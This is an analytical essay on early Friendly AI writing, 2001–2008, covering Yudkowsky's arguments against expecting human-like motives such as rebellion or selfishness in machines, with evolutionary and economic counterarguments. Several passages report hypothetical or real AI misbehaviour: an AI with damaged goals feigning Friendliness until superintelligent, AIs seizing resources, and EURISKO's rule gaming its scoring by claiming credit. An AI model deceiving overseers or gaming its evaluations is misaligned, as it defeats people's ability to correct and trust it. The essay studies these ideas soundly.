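# Anthropomorphic expectations about machine goals in early Friendly AI writing, 2001 to 2008

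## What Friendly AI writing was and what it argued against

Friendly AI is artificial intelligence whose actions benefit humans and do not harm them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher, gave the idea this name in 2001 and also used it for the project of building such a system. He worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit organisation that he founded in 2000 to build safe advanced AI, according to *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023). A good part of his writing there up to 2008 concerns a mistake in forecasting. People tend to predict what a machine will want by imagining what a human would want in its place. This is a form of anthropomorphism, which means expecting human-like properties, here human-like motives, in something that is not human.

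Yudkowsky argued against two expectations in particular. One is that an AI will rebel against its makers, out of resentment at its treatment or out of self-interest. The other is that an AI will become good by becoming intelligent. The two forecasts are opposite, but both assume the machine has a motive familiar from human life, and he began his reply to each by asking where that motive would have come from. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the resulting view its best-known form, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's intelligence sets almost no limit on what its ultimate goals could be.

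### The texts, 2001 to 2008

The first long statement came from Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, which the institute launched on 15 June of that year after circulating several drafts. Most of this nearly book-length work is about how to design a goal system that stays Friendly while the machine rewrites itself. Friendliness meant outward behaviour and did not commit the designer to any particular inner mechanism, such as a copy of the human instincts for friendship. Yudkowsky split the task into content (getting a given decision right), acquisition (building a system that can learn what Friendly behaviour is) and structure (building one that wants to learn it), and thought that only structure was unique to the field. In a long section titled "Beyond Anthropomorphism", he calls anthropomorphic thinking "the curse of futurists" and tries to identify particular features of human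 thought that people had wrongly attributed to AIs.

A year later, Yudkowsky turned from goals to intelligence itself in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002). He argued that intelligence is a system of many specialised parts that depend on one another, and that AI researchers had wasted decades looking for a single principle behind it. He took the paper's biology from John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, and his argument about motives relies on the same biology.

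*Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky, 2008), a chapter in the Oxford University Press collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*, is the most compact version of the argument. It opens with a section on "anthropomorphic bias". Yudkowsky dated his draft of the chapter 31 August 2006 (Yudkowsky, 2006). In 2007 and 2008 he also argued the same points at length in posts on Overcoming Bias, a blog to which the economist Robin Hanson contributed. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) later collected their dispute of late 2008 about how fast an AI might improve itself.

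Burden and colleagues note that Yudkowsky has since called most of his work from before 2002 obsolete, which includes *Creating Friendly AI*. The 2001 text is still relevant because the biological core of its argument about motives reappears in 2002, in 2006 and on the blog in 2008, usually in a shorter and tighter form.

### The machine he had in mind

Yudkowsky was writing about what he called a seed AI, a program that improves its own code after programmers build the first version, including its goal system. His default scenario was a single seed AI that becomes superintelligent and so has, at least potentially, nearly absolute physical power over the world. For planning purposes, he assumed that the rise to superintelligence might take weeks or hours. He also ruled out any safety measure that relied on the machine being stupid or believing something false, because such a measure would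 fail in the long run. The outcome would therefore depend almost entirely on the machine's goals.

The 2001 text explains wanting by distinguishing two kinds of goal. An agent wants a final goal ("supergoal" in the text) for its own sake, and an instrumental goal ("subgoal") only because it serves a final goal. An instrumental goal therefore gets its value from the machine's prediction that it will lead to a final goal. Yudkowsky gave a numerical example. Suppose the machine assigns a desirability of 23.75 to doing A and 8.94 to not doing A. It will do A, and the net desirability of A is the difference, 14.81. If an event E has an 83 per cent chance of leading to A, E acquires a desirability of 0.83 × 14.81, or about 12.29. The machine has no other reason to value E, so E loses this desirability if the machine stops expecting it to lead to A.

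A chess program, for example, may count pieces when it evaluates a position, but pieces are valuable in chess only for winning. Beliefs matter as much as goals in this scheme. A mind that wants a wet sponge and believes that fire makes sponges wet will set the sponge on fire.

Yudkowsky thought that many mistakes in speculation about Friendly AI came from confusing final goals with instrumental ones. Experience with humans is poor training for telling the two apart, because it isn't obvious which level of a person's mind holds the final goals. They could plausibly be considered philosophical aims, emotions, or pleasure and pain. He called the human arrangement a "godawful mess" and expected a machine's goals to be cleaner because somebody would have designed them.

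This picture differs from the AI systems of the 2020s in where a machine's goals come from, which matters for everything Yudkowsky concluded. A language model, as Burden and colleagues describe it, predicts the next word in a sequence based on the text it was trained on. Nobody writes out its goals. Whatever in it resembles a motive comes from training, and people with human motives wrote most of the training text. The seed AI of 2001 would have read human writing too, since Yudkowsky supposed that it would go through archives of the internet, but he treated that reading as a source of information about humans. The machine would learn that people hit back when somebody hits them, without acquiring a wish to hit back.

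Yudkowsky knew about trained neural networks and had a low opinion of them. Enthusiasts had advertised early networks as sharing the parallel architecture of the human brain. He wrote that they could at most have claimed a resemblance to an earthworm's brain, and that even this would have been wrong. The later chapter compares the faith that a trained network would turn out "intelligent" to alchemy. But in the same passage, Yudkowsky described a route to AI that seems much less dated, in which researchers pile up algorithms that work, without any deep understanding of the combined system, and believe without good reason that the result will be friendly. He listed this as a path to catastrophe. So he did foresee an AI that its makers would not understand, but his argument about motives does not start from an AI made by imitating human text.

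### One organism in 1,024

That argument starts with a concept from biology, the complex functional adaptation, which is an evolved trait made of many parts that work only together. The eye is the standard example. Yudkowsky regards anger as another, with as much internal organisation as an organ.

Imagine an adaptation with ten necessary parts, one gene for each, and let each gene be present, independently of the others, in half the population. The chance that a given organism has all ten is

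(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024.

In the 2008 chapter's calculation, about one animal in a thousand gets the working trait, and the others carry pieces of it that do nothing. Yudkowsky had earlier done the same calculation for an eyeball. If the genes for retina, lens, cornea, iris and optic nerve each have a frequency of 20 per cent, 1 birth in 3,125 has a complete eye. With ten genes at 90 per cent each, only about 35 per cent of organisms have the full set, and raising that to about 90 per cent takes a frequency of 99 per cent for each gene. A trait with many essential parts is therefore reliable only if almost every organism has the genes for all of them.

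Such a trait can still evolve, despite the sum, because its parts arrive one at a time. In *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, a blog post of 24 June 2008, Yudkowsky used the example of a fur coat, which is an advantage only if the weather is reliably cold. Other genes are part of a gene's environment, just as the weather is. If gene B is useful only alongside gene A, B gains little until A is nearly universal. A therefore has to spread first, through whatever advantage it gives alone. Then B can spread, followed by a gene that depends on both, so that by the time the machinery is complex, the whole species shares it.

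In *On Universality and Uniqueness*, Tooby and Cosmides had used this reasoning to explain how psychologists can speak of one human nature when every human being is genetically unique. They argued that sexual reproduction reshuffles the genes in each generation, so a complex adaptation whose genes varied much from person to person would almost never form completely. Together, selection and this reshuffling push complex adaptations towards uniformity but leave room for variation elsewhere. In the chapter's example, one robin may have smoother feathers than another, but both have wings.

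The result covers only traits that need many genes at once, so it does not mean that all humans are alike. It allows people to differ in how easily they lose their tempers, provided they share the machinery for losing them. Yudkowsky allowed for such differences when he described a deep pool of shared adaptations under a "surface froth" of individual variation. He added that people attend almost wholly to the froth, because they compete over their differences and recognise one another by them.

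### Prediction by self-inspection

Because human brains are built alike, people can easily predict what someone else will do by imagining themselves in that person's place and seeing what they feel inclined to do. Yudkowsky called this querying your own brain. Our ancestors could rely on it because the only powerful intelligences they met were other humans. The method works so smoothly that nobody notices the assumption that the other mind is like their own, just as no anthropologist thinks to report that a newly discovered tribe eats food and tells stories.

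Nothing warns people when the method stops working. Yudkowsky's explanation was that the instinct evolved when humans were the only intelligent beings around, so nothing selected for a limit on its use. His best example of experts making this mistake was from biology. Before the 1960s, many biologists tried to predict the effects of natural selection by asking what they would do in its position, and they wrongly expected it to produce all sorts of nice results.

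A machine has no human ancestors, and humans occupy only a very small part of the range of possible minds. The 2001 text says that complex functional adaptations no more appear spontaneously in source code than pizzas grow on palm trees, so if a machine has something like anger, something must have put it there.

The biological calculation explains why a person can expect anger in a stranger, but by itself it gives no information about machines. To conclude that an AI should not be expected to have anger, one must also assume that no other process will have built anger into it, which is a claim about how the AI came to exist. This assumption is reasonable for a program with a goal system that engineers write by hand, but much less obvious for a system that learns from what angry people have written.

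### Barrett and Keil's experiment

Yudkowsky cited a study about God as evidence that people anthropomorphise against their own stated beliefs. In *Conceptualizing a Nonnatural Entity*, Barrett and Keil (1996) compared what university students professed about God on a questionnaire with what they assumed about God while following a story. On the questionnaire, 17 of 18 agreed that God can carry on several mental activities at once. The students also heard eight short recorded stories and, after each one, had to say quickly whether it had included particular information. Most did this before the questionnaire, because answering the questionnaire first seemed to improve performance on the items about God.

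In one story, a boy trapped in a river starts to pray while God is answering another prayer elsewhere in the world. Before long, God moves the rock that is trapping the boy. One test item was that God had just finished answering another prayer when God helped the boy. The story does not include this, so a student who answers "yes" has added the assumption that God does one thing at a time. The correct answer to every item of this kind was "no". The students got 38.8 per cent of these items right, compared with 86.2 per cent of the items about ordinary facts in the stories.

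Fifteen other students heard the stories with a computer named Uncomp in place of God. The experimenters first read them a description of Uncomp twice. In it, the United Nations has built Uncomp from tiny disks that cover every square centimetre of the earth. Uncomp has no centre, never moves, and can do many things in many places at once. On a seven-question quiz about this description, 14 of the 15 students made no mistakes. After hearing the stories, they got 49.1 per cent of the Uncomp items right, against 81.5 per cent for ordinary facts, and some of them remembered Uncomp moving. After a correction for each student's general accuracy, the scores were 59.9 per cent for Uncomp and 45.1 per cent for God, so the students treated the computer as less human than God.

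Yudkowsky concluded that people who consciously believe an AI is unlike a human still picture it as human. In his summary, he mentions both the questions and a task in which subjects retold stories in their own words, but he doesn't make clear that all the retold stories were about God and none were about Uncomp. Thirteen further students did the retelling task, and half of their 52 versions contained human-like additions.

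The larger difficulty for AI forecasting is that the items measured attention, the senses and location. None tested whether students would attribute resentment, ambition or kindness to a computer. They could hardly have done so, because the description said that Uncomp existed to keep peace and do good, and that it ran one program for ethics and another for emotions. A student who said Uncomp had feelings could just have been repeating the description. The 49.1 per cent is also close to what random guessing would give on yes-or-no questions, and Barrett and Keil thought the idea of Uncomp was probably too new and complicated for most students to apply. The study supports the claim that people think of an unfamiliar agent in human terms when they process a story quickly, but the claim about motives needs other evidence.

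A second experiment in the same paper is at least as relevant to forecasters, who are not usually limited to a two-second pause. Students had the stories in print and could take as long as they liked. One group read about three invented beings, Mog, Beebo and Swek, and could consult a list of each being's unusual powers. Their corrected score was 92.5 per cent, and they showed almost no sign of picturing the beings as human. Another group read about God and were told to think of God as "radically different from a human". They scored 55.9 per cent, no better than the 62.2 per cent of students who were not told this.

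So people can avoid the error, at least in writing and with time to spare. A list of specific differences helped these students a great deal when they had no prior picture of the agent, but a general resolution to think of it as alien did not help them. This fits Yudkowsky's 2001 remark that almost everyone agrees in the abstract that AIs will be alien, and is then shocked by each particular instance. It also supports his method in that text of taking human traits one at a time and asking what produced each.

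## The expectation that machines would rebel, and the 2001 case against it

Some people who expected AI to rebel gave reasons why a machine would acquire motives like ours, rather than simply assuming it would have them. Most of these reasons concerned evolution. In September 2000, when Yudkowsky had just begun the paper that became *Creating Friendly AI*, members of a mailing list were debating them in a thread titled "Why would AI want to be friendly?"

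One of them, Eugene Leitl (2000), in *Re: Why would AI want to be friendly?*, was confident that humans would never write a superintelligence by hand. He expected people either to copy biology, for instance by reproducing a brain's development in a machine, or to breed programs by selection. A bred machine would start out with whatever drives had helped its ancestors to win. On 2 October Leitl added that humans and machines would then evolve side by side with unequal fitness, and that one of them was going to lose.

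Competition between finished machines might have the same effect even if nobody breeds AIs in a laboratory. Perry Metzger (2004), in *Re: Darwinian dynamics unlikely to apply to superintelligence*, compared eliminating selection to eliminating gravitation. He thought selection pressure would last as long as resources were limited and several competing actors could pass on their traits. On this view, a machine that looks after itself leaves more copies than one that looks after us, whatever its programmers intended. *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, a later forum post, compares the programmed goal to a pencil balanced on its point, which skill can keep upright for a while but which never rights itself after falling. Robin Hanson (2008), in *Evolved Desires*, did the most exact work on what competition would make creatures want, although he did not predict a rebellion.

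Other people did not appeal to evolution. Some held that any superintelligence would maximise its own pleasure and minimise its own pain, because nothing else would be rational. Others expected a machine to treat its makers as they had treated it. They thought an enslaved mind would resent its treatment, so the only safe policy was to treat AIs well.

### A punch in the nose

Yudkowsky began his reply with a punch. When somebody punches a human in the nose, adrenaline pumps and the hands form fists before the person has thought about anything, and not hitting back takes self-restraint. When somebody punches a young AI, its attention shifts to an unexpected bad event, and that is all that happens automatically. It has to work out the rest. Yudkowsky set out the chain of causes it would be reasoning about:

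1. The human has some goal that the AI does not know.
2. As a means to that goal, the human wants to cause punch-damage to the AI.
3. As a means to the damage, the human wants to punch the AI.
4. The human therefore aims to bring a fist to a certain position and velocity relative to the AI.
5. The fist travels towards a point in space, and the AI's nose stays at that point.
6. The fist hits the nose.
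7. The AI suffers damage.

To prevent another punch, the AI has to choose one link in this chain to change, which Yudkowsky called the key variable. An infant AI cannot model the first four steps, so it picks the position of its own nose, which it controls, and decides not to stand there next time. An AI that can explain human actions by human purposes will see that this fails, because the human will aim at its nose wherever it stands. It can block the collision, keep the human from deciding to punch, or remove the unknown motive at the top of the chain, and it will choose whichever is easiest to change. Yudkowsky imagined it asking whether the punch was necessary, and whether it should punch itself in the nose every so often. After a programmer explains that the punch was not necessary, the AI asks the attacker to stop valuing the outcome in which somebody has punched it.

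Hitting back would not be an obvious option for an AI that a human has punched. A return punch in itself just damages a human, which the AI has no reason to want. Before it could see any point in retaliating, the AI would have to understand that somebody had attacked *it*. Yudkowsky used the example of a traffic-control AI that needs at least 512 gigabytes of memory to model congestion well. When a technophobe removes one gigabyte, the AI notices a conflict with one of its instrumental goals, but it would still have to work out whether the attacker hates the AI, dislikes memory chips or wants more traffic jams. It might learn about opposition from chess, where whatever one player wants is bad for the other, and then guess that it and the human are opponents in a similar way.

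An AI that has been punched might consider punching back because of Tit for Tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. Punching back would help only by changing how other people behave later, and only if those people take possible retaliation into account. Onlookers might also decide to destroy a machine that has hit a human. Yudkowsky expected a return punch to be far more trouble than it was worth, and he wanted a well-designed Friendly AI to have a precautionary rule against attacking humans even when it looked like a good idea.

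Yudkowsky had often heard the objection that an AI would notice that retaliation is sometimes useful and build the instinct into itself, because an instinct is quicker than reasoning. He thought this was true only of brains. A human brain has about a hundred trillion synapses working in parallel, but each runs at only about 200 steps a second, so every extra step in a chain of thought is slow and an instinct saves a lot of time. His imagined AI has 32 processors, each running at two billion steps a second. Once it has worked out that retaliation serves its final goals, it can retrace the reasoning in a moment. He estimated that replacing the reasoning with an instinct would make the response perhaps 0.01 per cent faster, or at most 1 per cent, because nearly all the work is in moving the fist or thinking of something to say.

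This gain is small, and the instinct also operates when hitting back would damage the AI's final goals. The AI judges the proposed change by its current final goals, so it would reject the change. Yudkowsky pointed out that the objector's worry is the AI's reason to refuse, since the less sensitive the instinct is to context, the worse it looks to an AI that cares about the consequences. Humans never had this choice. Their retaliation instinct is older than general intelligence, and as far as he knew genes cannot store abstract knowledge such as "punching back makes future punches less likely".

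The percentages are guesses, but the argument would hold even if they were far off. It requires a fast serial machine that derives every policy from explicit final goals and uses those goals to decide how to modify itself. Programmers who write a goal system can try to give it that structure. But a machine that gets its dispositions from training can develop a reflex to hit back before it is able to weigh the consequences.

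### Goals with a self at the centre

Yudkowsky regarded retaliation as a stand-in for the general case and selfishness as the important one. By selfishness he meant any goal system centred on the agent who has it, which includes ordinary concern for one's own welfare. He wrote that human goals have much the same structure in everybody, but contain the variable "I", for which each person substitutes a different name. Natural selection explains this because the individual is the main unit that survives and reproduces. By extension, the same pressure also produced care for children, relatives and trading partners.

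In one of the best arguments in the 2001 text, Yudkowsky concluded that an observer-centred goal system is something that selection adds to a mind. Many people suppose instead that a mind values itself simply because it is a self. But if self-concern came from a goal system's ability to refer to itself, the mind would value the goal system, which is only one component of the agent. People value the whole human being, which is what reproduces. An AI without an observer-centred goal system never had personal interests, so it differs from a selfless person who has given them up.

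He illustrated this by imagining that you point at a young AI and say "Look at that!", and the AI turns around to see what is behind it. An older AI would understand that you see something important in it, but would not be inclined to agree. It would still look after its own code and memory where its work required them, just as a person may rely on a computer at every step of a plan without coming to value the computer for its own sake.

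Yudkowsky gave the same reply to the fear of a slave revolt. He agreed that keeping a selfish mind enslaved would be untenable, especially if it could rewrite itself. But a mind can resent orders only if they frustrate desires of its own. In the text's list of frequent questions, the answer to whether AIs will serve their own goals instead of humanity's begins, "What goals? Where would these goals come from?" Friendliness was to be what the AI wanted, with no separate desires underneath.

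The question is fair to ask of somebody who expects selfishness to appear from nowhere, but it is decisive only if the programmers' work is the sole source of the AI's goals, so that a reader could inspect what they wrote and find no mention of the AI's welfare. Yudkowsky's own account of simple selfishness raises another difficulty. People who proposed building selfish AIs usually wanted self-valuation to be the only final goal, and he warned that the result would be selfish in the way a bacterium is, without the limits that other instincts place on human selfishness. A goal this simple is not a complex functional adaptation, so the argument that complex machinery does not arise by accident does not rule it out. He needed a separate reason to think that an error would not produce it.

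### Four candidates for chief

His reason came from an account of self-serving beliefs. In his example, four equally competent people each want to be chief of a tribe twenty thousand years ago. The first says openly that he wants the perks. The second wants to serve the tribe and expects to do about as well as anyone else. The third also wants to serve the tribe and believes, sincerely but wrongly, that he will do far better than his rivals. The fourth wants the perks but lies, promising to do better than the others.

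Nobody has a reason to support the man who wants the perks. The modest candidate has no campaign promise to make, and the liar faces listeners who have evolved to detect lies. The man who overestimates himself has the advantage because he can honestly make grand promises. Yudkowsky concluded that selection favours people who seek power and honestly believe they seek it for the good of others. This bias evolves among what he called imperfectly deceptive social organisms, creatures that lie to one another and sometimes get caught.

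Yudkowsky argued that machines did not evolve under the social pressure that led humans to bend their beliefs in their own favour. He thought an AI was as likely to start bending its beliefs in favour of a tadpole in a puddle as in favour of itself. To recreate that pressure deliberately, somebody would have to let AIs compete, cooperate and lie to one another, and give them something like a face, an outward sign of belief that is hard to fake. He did not believe that this could happen by accident.

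The four candidates are an illustration with no data behind them, though the mechanism is plausible and the conditions are usefully specific. The argument is weakest on errors. Yudkowsky admitted that a malfunction is more likely to make the AI value some structure inside itself than a tadpole, but said that a self-valuing malfunction should be no more likely to "carry through" than one that makes the AI value an arbitrary quark. If self-valuing errors happen more often and survive equally often, more of them will remain. His scheme relies on the AI using its existing goals to recognise and correct such errors, which again assumes a goal system of the kind he hoped to design.

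### Pain, trade and friendship

Yudkowsky responded to the claim that every mind seeks pleasure and avoids pain by asking what pain is for. In humans it discourages the behaviour that caused it, signals damage, and pulls attention away from everything else. He described an AI that wants to cross a room, gets distracted, slips on a banana peel and breaks a toe. The AI can reason that the distraction delayed its arrival, lower the priority of the mental routines that distracted it, and raise the priority of those that produced the suggestion to look at the floor. It can also decide to keep weight off the toe because it will have other rooms to cross. In this example, deliberate reasoning serves all the functions of pain. Evolution used pain because animals that could not reason needed built-in feedback.

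In a subtler version of the claim, whatever part of a mind registers success must become its real goal. Yudkowsky called this the wirehead fallacy. If a counter of achieved goals replaces the goals, he asked, why doesn't the mind's belief about the counter replace the counter? More important, an agent uses its current goals to choose between futures. If an AI wants people to be safe and foresees a future in which a fault gives it intense pleasure while nobody is safe, it will regard that future as a failure. This argument is convincing for an agent whose goals concern the outside world, but it gives no reassurance about a machine whose builders had made a high reading on the counter its goal.

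The economic argument for selfish AI was that capitalist economies outperform command economies, so a community of self-interested AIs should outperform a community of Friendly ones that share everything. Yudkowsky replied that Friendly AIs need not share everything. If sending resources to the most effective thinkers gives the best results, AIs with a common goal can do that, and they can trade or even imitate selfishness wherever it helps. In his view, humans rely on markets because evolution could get them to cooperate only through self-interest. Friendly AIs, he argued, could cooperate in all the ways humans can, and in others that selfishness rules out.

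Yudkowsky divided friendship into two parts. The first is the reason any agent living among rough equals has to stay on good terms with them, since they have things it wants and could hurt it. He expected AIs with almost any final goal to work this out, including one that wanted to build a 200-foot cheesecake and one that wanted to exterminate humanity. But this motive lasts only while the agents remain roughly equal. The second part is the loyalty human friends show even when it is not in their interest. Yudkowsky suspected that evolution favoured such loyalty partly because the world is unpredictable and partly because people prefer allies who will stand by them in hard times.

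An AI would have that second kind of loyalty only if somebody built it in. A machine that is kind because we are kind to it is therefore safe only while it is weak enough to need us. Programmers could try to make it permanently loyal on condition that humans treat it well early on, but he could not see why this would be easier than making it unconditionally Friendly, and it would add the risk that the machine might repay its makers with 1 per cent of the galaxy and keep the rest. This part of his argument hardly depends on who writes the goals, because it concerns what is useful to an agent given how much power it and others have.

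### Hostility without resentment

Yudkowsky (2001) announced a draft of the text in April of that year, in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*. The draft's contents page described political rebellion by AIs as "just plain silly", but by June the heading read "absurdity" instead. The argument under that heading is short because it relies on earlier ones. Yudkowsky argues that tribal politics helped decide who got food and mates for millions of years, so our ancestors evolved emotions for detecting and resenting exploitation, resenting low status, and overthrowing and replacing the chief when they had the chance. Programs have no comparable history, so he concludes that rebellion is natural only to evolved organisms.

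Yudkowsky still thought AI could be dangerous. An AI whose Friendliness had failed might take actions that people would call hostile, and he considered the case in which it tried to exterminate humanity. He denied only that it would do so out of hidden, burning resentment, or make speeches like a film villain. He also wrote that a mature AI with damaged goals would probably realise that its programmers were now in its way, and that its best plan would be to feign Friendliness until it became superintelligent.

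To the programmers, this would look very much like a conspiracy. Someone who predicted a revolt could therefore be right that it would happen but wrong about why. The motive still matters because it affects which precautions would help. If AIs rebel out of resentment, kinder treatment might prevent it, or failing that, stronger restraints. Neither corrects a wrong final goal, and Yudkowsky held that once an AI stops wanting to be Friendly, its makers have already lost.

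### If somebody bred the machine

The case so far assumes that AIs do not evolve, which Leitl denied. Yudkowsky thought that breeding was a poor way to build a mind. In his example, a project has 1,000 units of computing power and needs 10 units to test each proposed change. It can use 990 units to think up a single excellent change, think up ten changes at 90 units each or fifty at 10 units each, or test a hundred blind mutations. Including tests, each option uses all 1,000 units. Natural evolution could use only the last method, and each test required a whole organism. Yudkowsky expected thinking to be a better use of computing power than testing blind mutations, except in very immature AIs or for very small components, such as a sorting routine.

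He also denied that breeding would produce human drives, arguing that an evolved machine gets the drives its tests reward. He imagined copying an AI many times, mutating the copies blindly, and keeping those that played the best chess. These AIs would evolve an instinct for preserving pawns, but none for preserving their own memory, which only a lost game would threaten. People tend to assume that anything called "evolution" produces self-preservation and a wish to reproduce. But even if the first AI wanted to reproduce and played well for that reason, the extra motive would not improve its play, and over the generations only a plain drive to win would remain.

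That answers the claim that evolved AIs must turn out like us, but it gives no reason to trust them. Yudkowsky did not know what undirected evolution would produce and could think of no way to make it acceptably safe. He thought that if the breeding consisted of organisms "running around eating each other", the selection pressures would be observer-centred, as they were for our ancestors. So he accepted much of the pessimists' conditional claim. On 25 September, Leitl (2000) had guessed that Yudkowsky avoided evolutionary methods because their products were so unlikely to be friendly.

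J. R. Molloy (2000), in *Re: Why would AI want to be friendly?*, drew a more optimistic conclusion from the same premise. If people breed AIs, Molloy argued, they can cull the unfriendly prototypes at every stage, so that selection favours friendliness. This is a sensible reply to the view that selection can only produce selfishness, but breeders can cull only what they notice, and an AI clever enough to feign Friendliness would pass. Three days later, Leitl was asked how to ensure that AIs stay friendly and knew of no method. He thought only one thing might work, which was to build no evolved AIs until human minds could also run on computers.

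Yudkowsky's safeguard was to avoid using evolution, and his institute had no plans to use it. This safeguard does not protect anyone from another project that uses evolution, and he conceded that evolutionary projects might have ten times the money and hardware of their rivals.

### Selection among machines that nobody bred

Metzger's argument requires only a population, not a breeding programme. In *Re: Why would AI want to be friendly?*, Yudkowsky (2000) had already questioned whether a population of AIs would exist. Leitl expected the first AI to pull ahead by improving itself, wipe out its competitors, and then multiply and diversify. Yudkowsky asked him which final goal would make diversifying a good idea. A single AI with no reason to create rivals is not subject to selection, and Leitl accepted that evolution requires a population.

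A fuller answer came from Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, a blog post that opens by quoting Metzger. Its central formula is Price's equation, which in its simplest form reads:

change in average characteristic = covariance (relative fitness, characteristic)

A trait spreads only to the extent that it varies with reproductive success, and the effect builds up only if offspring inherit the trait accurately. Corporations compete, die and occasionally spin off new firms, but a spin-off resembles its parent so loosely that any effect of selection is lost within a few generations. DNA copies itself with about one error per hundred million bases per generation, which is accurate enough for a gene with a 3 per cent advantage to spread through a population in 768 generations. Another gene can then come to depend on it.

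Accurate copying can also prevent evolution, because without variation there is nothing to select. Yudkowsky imagined tiny self-copying machines with encrypted instructions, so that any error would scramble the whole plan instead of producing a working variant. Even if a flaw outside the instructions were passed on and let a machine copy itself in 999.99999 seconds instead of 1,000, the advantage would be one part in a hundred million. He concluded that complex adaptations require replication, substantial variation in both traits and reproduction, a lasting link between traits and reproduction, faithful inheritance, frequent turnover of the population, and a great many repetitions. Metzger had disputed the turnover condition in 2004. Many single-celled organisms evolve without a fixed lifespan, and he expected death to stay common whenever less prepared entities met better prepared ones.

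A reader of the 2007 post made a stronger objection. Each copying machine might have a circuit that stops it from multiplying. If a mutation in one machine breaks the circuit for its offspring, they will multiply without limit after a single step of selection, even though no new complex structure has evolved. Yudkowsky's conditions apply to building an eye or an instinct from nothing, but machines that are already complex don't need to build anything. If many developers release AIs with different goals, and buyers copy the ones that win, a few rounds of copying could make a self-serving type common.

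Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, has since revived the argument in roughly this form. According to *the selfish machine*, a forum post about his paper, he holds that AI systems already undergo natural selection through competition among corporations and militaries. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich examine the claim that this will give AIs drives for self-preservation, dominance and resources, and do not find it compelling as it stands. The disagreement is now more about how far developers and customers, who do the selecting, will reward selfish behaviour than about biology.

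### Hanson's "Evolved Desires"

In his post of 5 December 2008, Hanson accepted that selection shapes desires and tried to work out which desires it favors. He wrote that either a single power will control the future or many powers will compete, and that if many compete, some strategies for perpetuating oneself will come to dominate. He started with patience. Creatures that reproduce sexually value resources for a child or sibling half as much as resources for themselves, because they share half their genes with that relative. A generation later, only relatives this distant are left to benefit, so these creatures also discount the future by half per generation. Asexual creatures do not, which gives them an advantage where patience matters. An AI that reproduces by copying itself would presumably count as asexual.

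Hanson's main result concerns risk. Let r be the factor by which a lineage multiplies in one period. After many periods, the lineage's size is the product of these factors. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so a lineage that does well in the long run behaves as if it were maximising the average of log r in each period. Hanson claimed that this holds for a wide range of attitudes to the final outcome, provided the periods are not perfectly correlated. Creatures shaped this way would hardly mind risks that fall on some relatives and spare others, but would be very averse to a risk that could hit the whole lineage at once.

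A reader named Wei tested the claim with an example. In each of 3,000 periods, an asexual creature can either leave 100 offspring or gamble on an even chance of leaving 1 or 1,000. All gamblers in a given period have the same luck. The base-10 logarithm of the number of offspring is 2 for the safe choice and averages (0 + 3)/2 = 1.5 for the gamble. In a typical run about half the gambles succeed, so the gamblers multiply by around 10⁴⁵⁰⁰ and the cautious by 10⁶⁰⁰⁰. Gambling still gives a higher *expected* number of descendants, more than 500³⁰⁰⁰ or about 10⁸⁰⁹⁷, because there is a minute chance of winning all 3,000 gambles and leaving a gigantic number of descendants. Wei objected that a creature that wanted the largest expected number should gamble every time, so its preferences had not become logarithmic. Even so, an observer would almost certainly find creatures from the cautious lineage.

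Hanson's disagreement with Carl Shulman, who wrote guest posts for the same debate, bears on whether machines would rebel. Shulman thought that evolved lineages would value their share of all accessible resources almost linearly. A 1 per cent chance of seizing everything would then be worth about as much as an equal share in a peaceful division among 100 lineages, which makes a war for the solar system conceivable. A lineage with logarithmic preferences would refuse that bet, because extinction would leave it with a share of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. In the comments, which Hanson and Yudkowsky later reprinted, Hanson explained that he had been answering confident claims that evolution would lead to terrible wars. His version of the evolutionary argument thus counts against an all-out war, but not against displacing humans when the risk is low.

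Yudkowsky accepted that evolved creatures would make logarithmic choices when options multiply their numbers and many more choices lie ahead, but he denied that evolution would make them value those choices for their own sake. A creature that wants only the largest final total will make the same cautious choices, as a means to that total, as a creature with logarithmic final goals. Selection acts only on differences in behaviour, so it cannot favour either one. He added that the two creatures could behave differently if lineages could sign reliable contracts, for example to give away 10 per cent of their resources now in return for new copies of themselves in a billion years. Hanson replied that nobody had analysed such a world and that the actual world had been "pretty multiplicative" so far. He kept his general approach, and in *On Evolved Values* (2021) he predicted that, with enough further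 evolution, our descendants will directly value having more descendants.

Yudkowsky's logical point is correct, and it supports his 2001 reply about trade. A Friendly AI that competes hard now so that it can protect people later is as fit as a selfish one, as long as the two behave alike. But when protecting people uses up resources that a rival spends on growth, competition would favor the rival. Anyone who expects many AIs to compete on equal terms for a long time has reason to worry about this. Yudkowsky worried less because he expected one AI to get far ahead of the rest.

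### Motives without ancestors

When people asked Yudkowsky about some new human-like behaviour, one of his stock answers was that his institute did not plan to use evolution, so there would be no selection pressure for it. This rules out the behaviour only if selection is the only way a machine could acquire it, and his own text describes several others. For example, an AI might form alliances or deceive people because doing so serves its final goals, or a reckless programmer might deliberately write a selfish goal.

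The text also quotes a real case from EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat described in 1983. EURISKO invented its own rules of thumb and scored the worth of each. One new rule quickly rose almost to the maximum score of 999, and the researchers at first could not see why. The rule was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a valuable conjecture appeared. Lenat eventually had to seal off a small part of the code so that the rest of the program could not alter it.

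The rule took credit for the work of others without having inherited that behaviour from tribal ancestors. There was arguably still a selection pressure, because the program scored its rules and this one exploited the scoring. But if scoring counts as selection, then so does any method of building AI that keeps what scores well and discards the rest, and the promise not to use evolution excludes few of the methods that involve selection. Yudkowsky treated the episode as a fault that a moderately mature AI would recognise and avoid.

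Credit-taking of this sort is far from full human resentment, and his argument that an AI would not develop resentment by accident still holds. However, the argument does not apply to copying from humans. A footnote to the punch example allows that a fairly stupid AI might retrieve the idea of punching back from its memories of human literature.

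## Film plots as evidence about machines

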